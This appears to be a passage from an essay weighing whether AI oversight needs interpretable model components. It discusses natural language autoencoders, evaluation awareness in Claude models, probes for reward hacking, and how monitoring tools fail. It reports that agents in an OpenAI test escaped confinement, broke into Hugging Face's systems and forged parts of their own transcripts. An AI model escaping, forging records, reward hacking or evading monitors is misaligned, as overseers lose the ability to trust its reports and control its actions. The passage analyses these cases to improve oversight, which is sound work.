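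A false claim about what the model was "thinking" is much harder to catch than a false claim about the text, which anyone can read. The researchers couldn't observe whether Opus 4.6 really believed it was being tested, so they made that belief more or less likely and checked whether the descriptions changed in the expected direction. The descriptions suggested evaluation awareness in 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark and less than 1% of ordinary conversations with users. They suggested it less often, or equally often, when researchers rewrote test questions to sound more natural.

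These percentages are useful for comparisons but shouldn't be taken literally. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if the description of even one token suggested a test. If one description in a thousand did so by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of responses wrongly counted would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. The method can also miss a lot. On a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, it found less evaluation awareness than the model openly expressed in writing.

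A deeper objection is that the verbalizer is as opaque as the model it describes, because it is itself a large language model. Nobody can trace a sentence in its description to a particular part of the model's activity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that the verbalizer could draw its own inferences and describe something that isn't there. This is less of a risk with a sparse autoencoder, because each feature's activation comes from a simple calculation.

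Accurate reconstruction doesn't answer the objection. Before the main training, the verbalizer learns to write by imitating Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested the effect of bad guesses on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. An autoencoder first trained on entirely implausible guesses reconstructed the activity nearly as well as one first trained on plausible guesses, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. This is possible because the reconstructor only has to decode the verbalizer's text, which doesn't have to be true. If the verbalizer always wrote about ships when the text was about taxes, the reconstructor could learn to read "ships" as "taxes".

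Bills and colleagues had a similar worry about labels that one copy of GPT-4 writes for another. A person who tried to predict the model's behaviour from a misleading label might discover the problem, which is a reason to have people do some of the simulating.

### Detectors that nobody can simulate

Perhaps an overseer doesn't need to understand an opaque tool if it has a good enough record. The simplest example is a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to recognise a pattern in a network's activity. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes that can detect reward hacking while a model is running. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task.

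An overseer can judge a probe by how often it catches cheating and how often it raises a false alarm. Suppose a developer tests one on 300 known cases of cheating, and it catches them all. If it really missed 1% of cases, the chance of such a perfect result would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the developer can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1%. Nobody has to know which neurons the probe relies on or be able to predict when it will respond. For detecting familiar failures, then, simulatability isn't necessary.

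The usual reply is that such rates may not hold on unfamiliar inputs, because the calculation assumes that future cases resemble the 300 in the test. If those came from programming tasks, the probe might miss a model that invents sources for a legal brief. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful techniques could get worse as AI develops.

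The reply is right about the rates, but it doesn't follow that an overseer must be able to simulate components. Simulation would help only if people could foresee where a detector will fail, and human judges usually couldn't tell the texts a feature missed from those it caught. Testing the probe on legal work would be a more direct way to find out whether it fails there. Understanding components would be most valuable for failures nobody has thought to test for, but it would then have to include more than when a component usually fires.

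Knowledge of components has a more practical advantage when there are no examples to train a detector on. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) had an AI agent or a simple search program select individual neurons in openly available models. It selected them by what activates them and what they add to the output, using passages, written descriptions and similar information. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training.

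Of the examples here, this one probably best supports treating simulatability as useful evidence, because a description can only help to select a detector if it is at least partly right about when the neuron fires. But the selection also used information about the neuron's effects, and no person had to make the predictions.

### An investigation without components

Some serious investigations have not used knowledge of components. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that METR's 91-page report never uses the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". The investigators relied mostly on about 1,300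 transcripts and the agents' message board.

They evidently learned a good deal this way, which counts against the claim that oversight always requires knowledge of components. But the agents had looked for ways to edit their own transcripts. METR found small successful forgeries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and couldn't rule out better ones it had missed. Internal activity would have provided evidence that didn't depend on the agents' account.

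People might not have been able to make sense of that evidence, as Henry acknowledges that tools for reading such long and complicated episodes are still immature. OpenAI says that a much simpler measure, its current system for monitoring written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

### Should interpretability aim for usefulness or understanding?

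Researchers disagree about how to judge this kind of work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe their move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems that matter for safety and measuring whether their methods help. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about this change, Nanda cites the work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. That work is a good example of the approach because the researchers learned something important about a safety test without explaining most of the model.

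Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar shift. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which would make their written reasoning less useful for monitoring. Another is that a growing number of incidents need investigation.

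Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but according to Lindsey, they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Giving them a supporting role seems sensible because the tools often invent details. Their warnings can prompt someone to look more closely even if some are wrong, but the absence of a warning is poor evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

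In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh thinks this approach may neglect understanding, since a method can improve a safety measure without teaching anyone how the model works. Researchers who keep only the methods that improve a measure may abandon work that reveals something about the model and would have led to understanding. Simpler methods that ignore the model's internals may do better on the measure anyway. According to yogesh, natural language autoencoders could fail on both understanding and safety measures, because nobody can trace their explanations and they may invent the thoughts an overseer is looking for.

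That verdict understates their usefulness, since they led researchers to real errors in the training data. But the researchers could confirm the errors by looking at the data. The objection is stronger when a description is the only evidence of what a model intends.

Others want a deeper understanding because they want guarantees. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that developers can currently find jailbreaks, tricks that get past a model's safeguards, only by trial and error. If they could look inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. He also argues that companies avoid AI in some high-stakes work because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour. A record of past performance cannot guarantee such limits, and neither can a list of accurate labels, because the list leaves out how the components work together.

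In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata is optimistic that such understanding is possible. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, including the neuron for cat faces and car fronts, and attributes the tangled neurons in Inception v1 mostly to ordinary design problems. Cammarata reports that with better designs, 99–100% of neurons in an image network's last layer are easy to interpret. This is hard to reconcile with Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that people predicted components of newer image networks no better than those of Inception v1. The results may differ because the networks differ, or because an expert may find a neuron easy to interpret when an ordinary person can't predict it.

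None of the audits or pre-release assessments compared auditors who could predict how components behave with auditors who couldn't, so it is unknown whether that ability would have helped them catch more failures.
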